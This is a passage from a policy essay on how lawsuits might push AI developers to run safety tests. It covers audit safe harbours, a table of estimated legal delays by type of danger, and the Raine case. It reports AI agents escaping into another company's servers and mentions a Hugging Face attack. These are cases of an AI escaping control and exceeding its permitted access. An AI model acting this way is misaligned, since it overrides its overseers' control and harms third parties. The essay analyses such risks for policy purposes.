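Ball largely agrees with van der Merwe and colleagues about catastrophes. According to Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, managers tend to ignore such extreme losses instead of spending money to prevent them. Ball would let developers volunteer for yearly audits by government-licensed private bodies. Developers that passed would be protected from suits over their customers' misuse, unless the developers had been reckless. The threat of liability would then encourage testing without requiring a jury to decide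 which tests were adequate. van der Merwe and colleagues warn that such protection could also stop safety practice from improving beyond what the auditors currently require.

Ball objects mainly to holding developers liable for misuse by customers. Ball wrote in 2025 that few people would dispute a developer's liability if its model escaped during testing and began defrauding strangers. The Hugging Face attack was not fraud, but it was similar enough to this example that even a critic of broad liability might accept a claim.

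### Estimated delays

These ranges are judgments informed by the histories and the first AI suits. They assume that legislatures do nothing.

| Danger | Delay from November 2022 | Assumption that matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries to users | 3 to 8 years | Courts hold developers responsible for harmful conversations |
| Small-scale loss of control | 5 to 10 years | Victims can recover financial losses |
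| Fraud and cyberattacks by others | 10 to 25 years | Courts expect developers to guard against customers' crimes |
| Mass-casualty misuse | More than 20 years, possibly never | Near misses are rare, and courts do not punish them heavily |
| Catastrophic loss of control | More than 20 years, possibly never | Small escapes give little warning of large ones |

A delay that was tolerable for cars could be far too long for AI, because AI's dangers can change much faster. A 1950 car presented much the same dangers in a crash as a 1934 car. But GPT-4 could not copy itself to another machine, and only 40 months after its release, OpenAI's agents escaped into another company's servers. Even a ten-year wait for testing could leave many generations of models untested for a danger that appeared in the first.

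### Keeping the tests that already exist

Lawsuits may be better at keeping companies testing than at getting them to start. The leading AI developers now test for dangerous capabilities, and courts would probably treat that custom as evidence against a competitor that does not test.

Both sides in the Raine case are already arguing about testing. According to the complaint, OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety tests of its GPT-4o model into a week to launch a day before a Google product. OpenAI answered that it had tested the model thoroughly, including for users' mental health, and that the model had passed. Ramakrishnan found no case in which a developer argued that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. Each developer claimed to have taken reasonable precautions, and it needs test records to make that claim convincing.

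But the same records can help the plaintiff, as with the heater firm's free test. Ramakrishnan thinks this problem is especially serious for AI, because society depends on developers to discover the risks. One suggested remedy is a law that increases damages if a developer did not employ independent investigators. Managers could also be personally liable if their company caused a catastrophe and had not employed such investigators.

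Plaintiffs may struggle to find experts who can explain why a test was inadequate. Many of the leading independent testers used to work for the developers, and their organisations need the developers' permission to examine new models. An expert who testifies against a developer may lose access to its next model.

The protection is also weakest for the tests that lawsuits would have been slowest to produce. A developer that dropped its mental health tests could expect another family to sue soon. But if all the leading developers dropped their biological weapons tests, the industry custom of running them would disappear too, and nobody could claim damages until after an attack.
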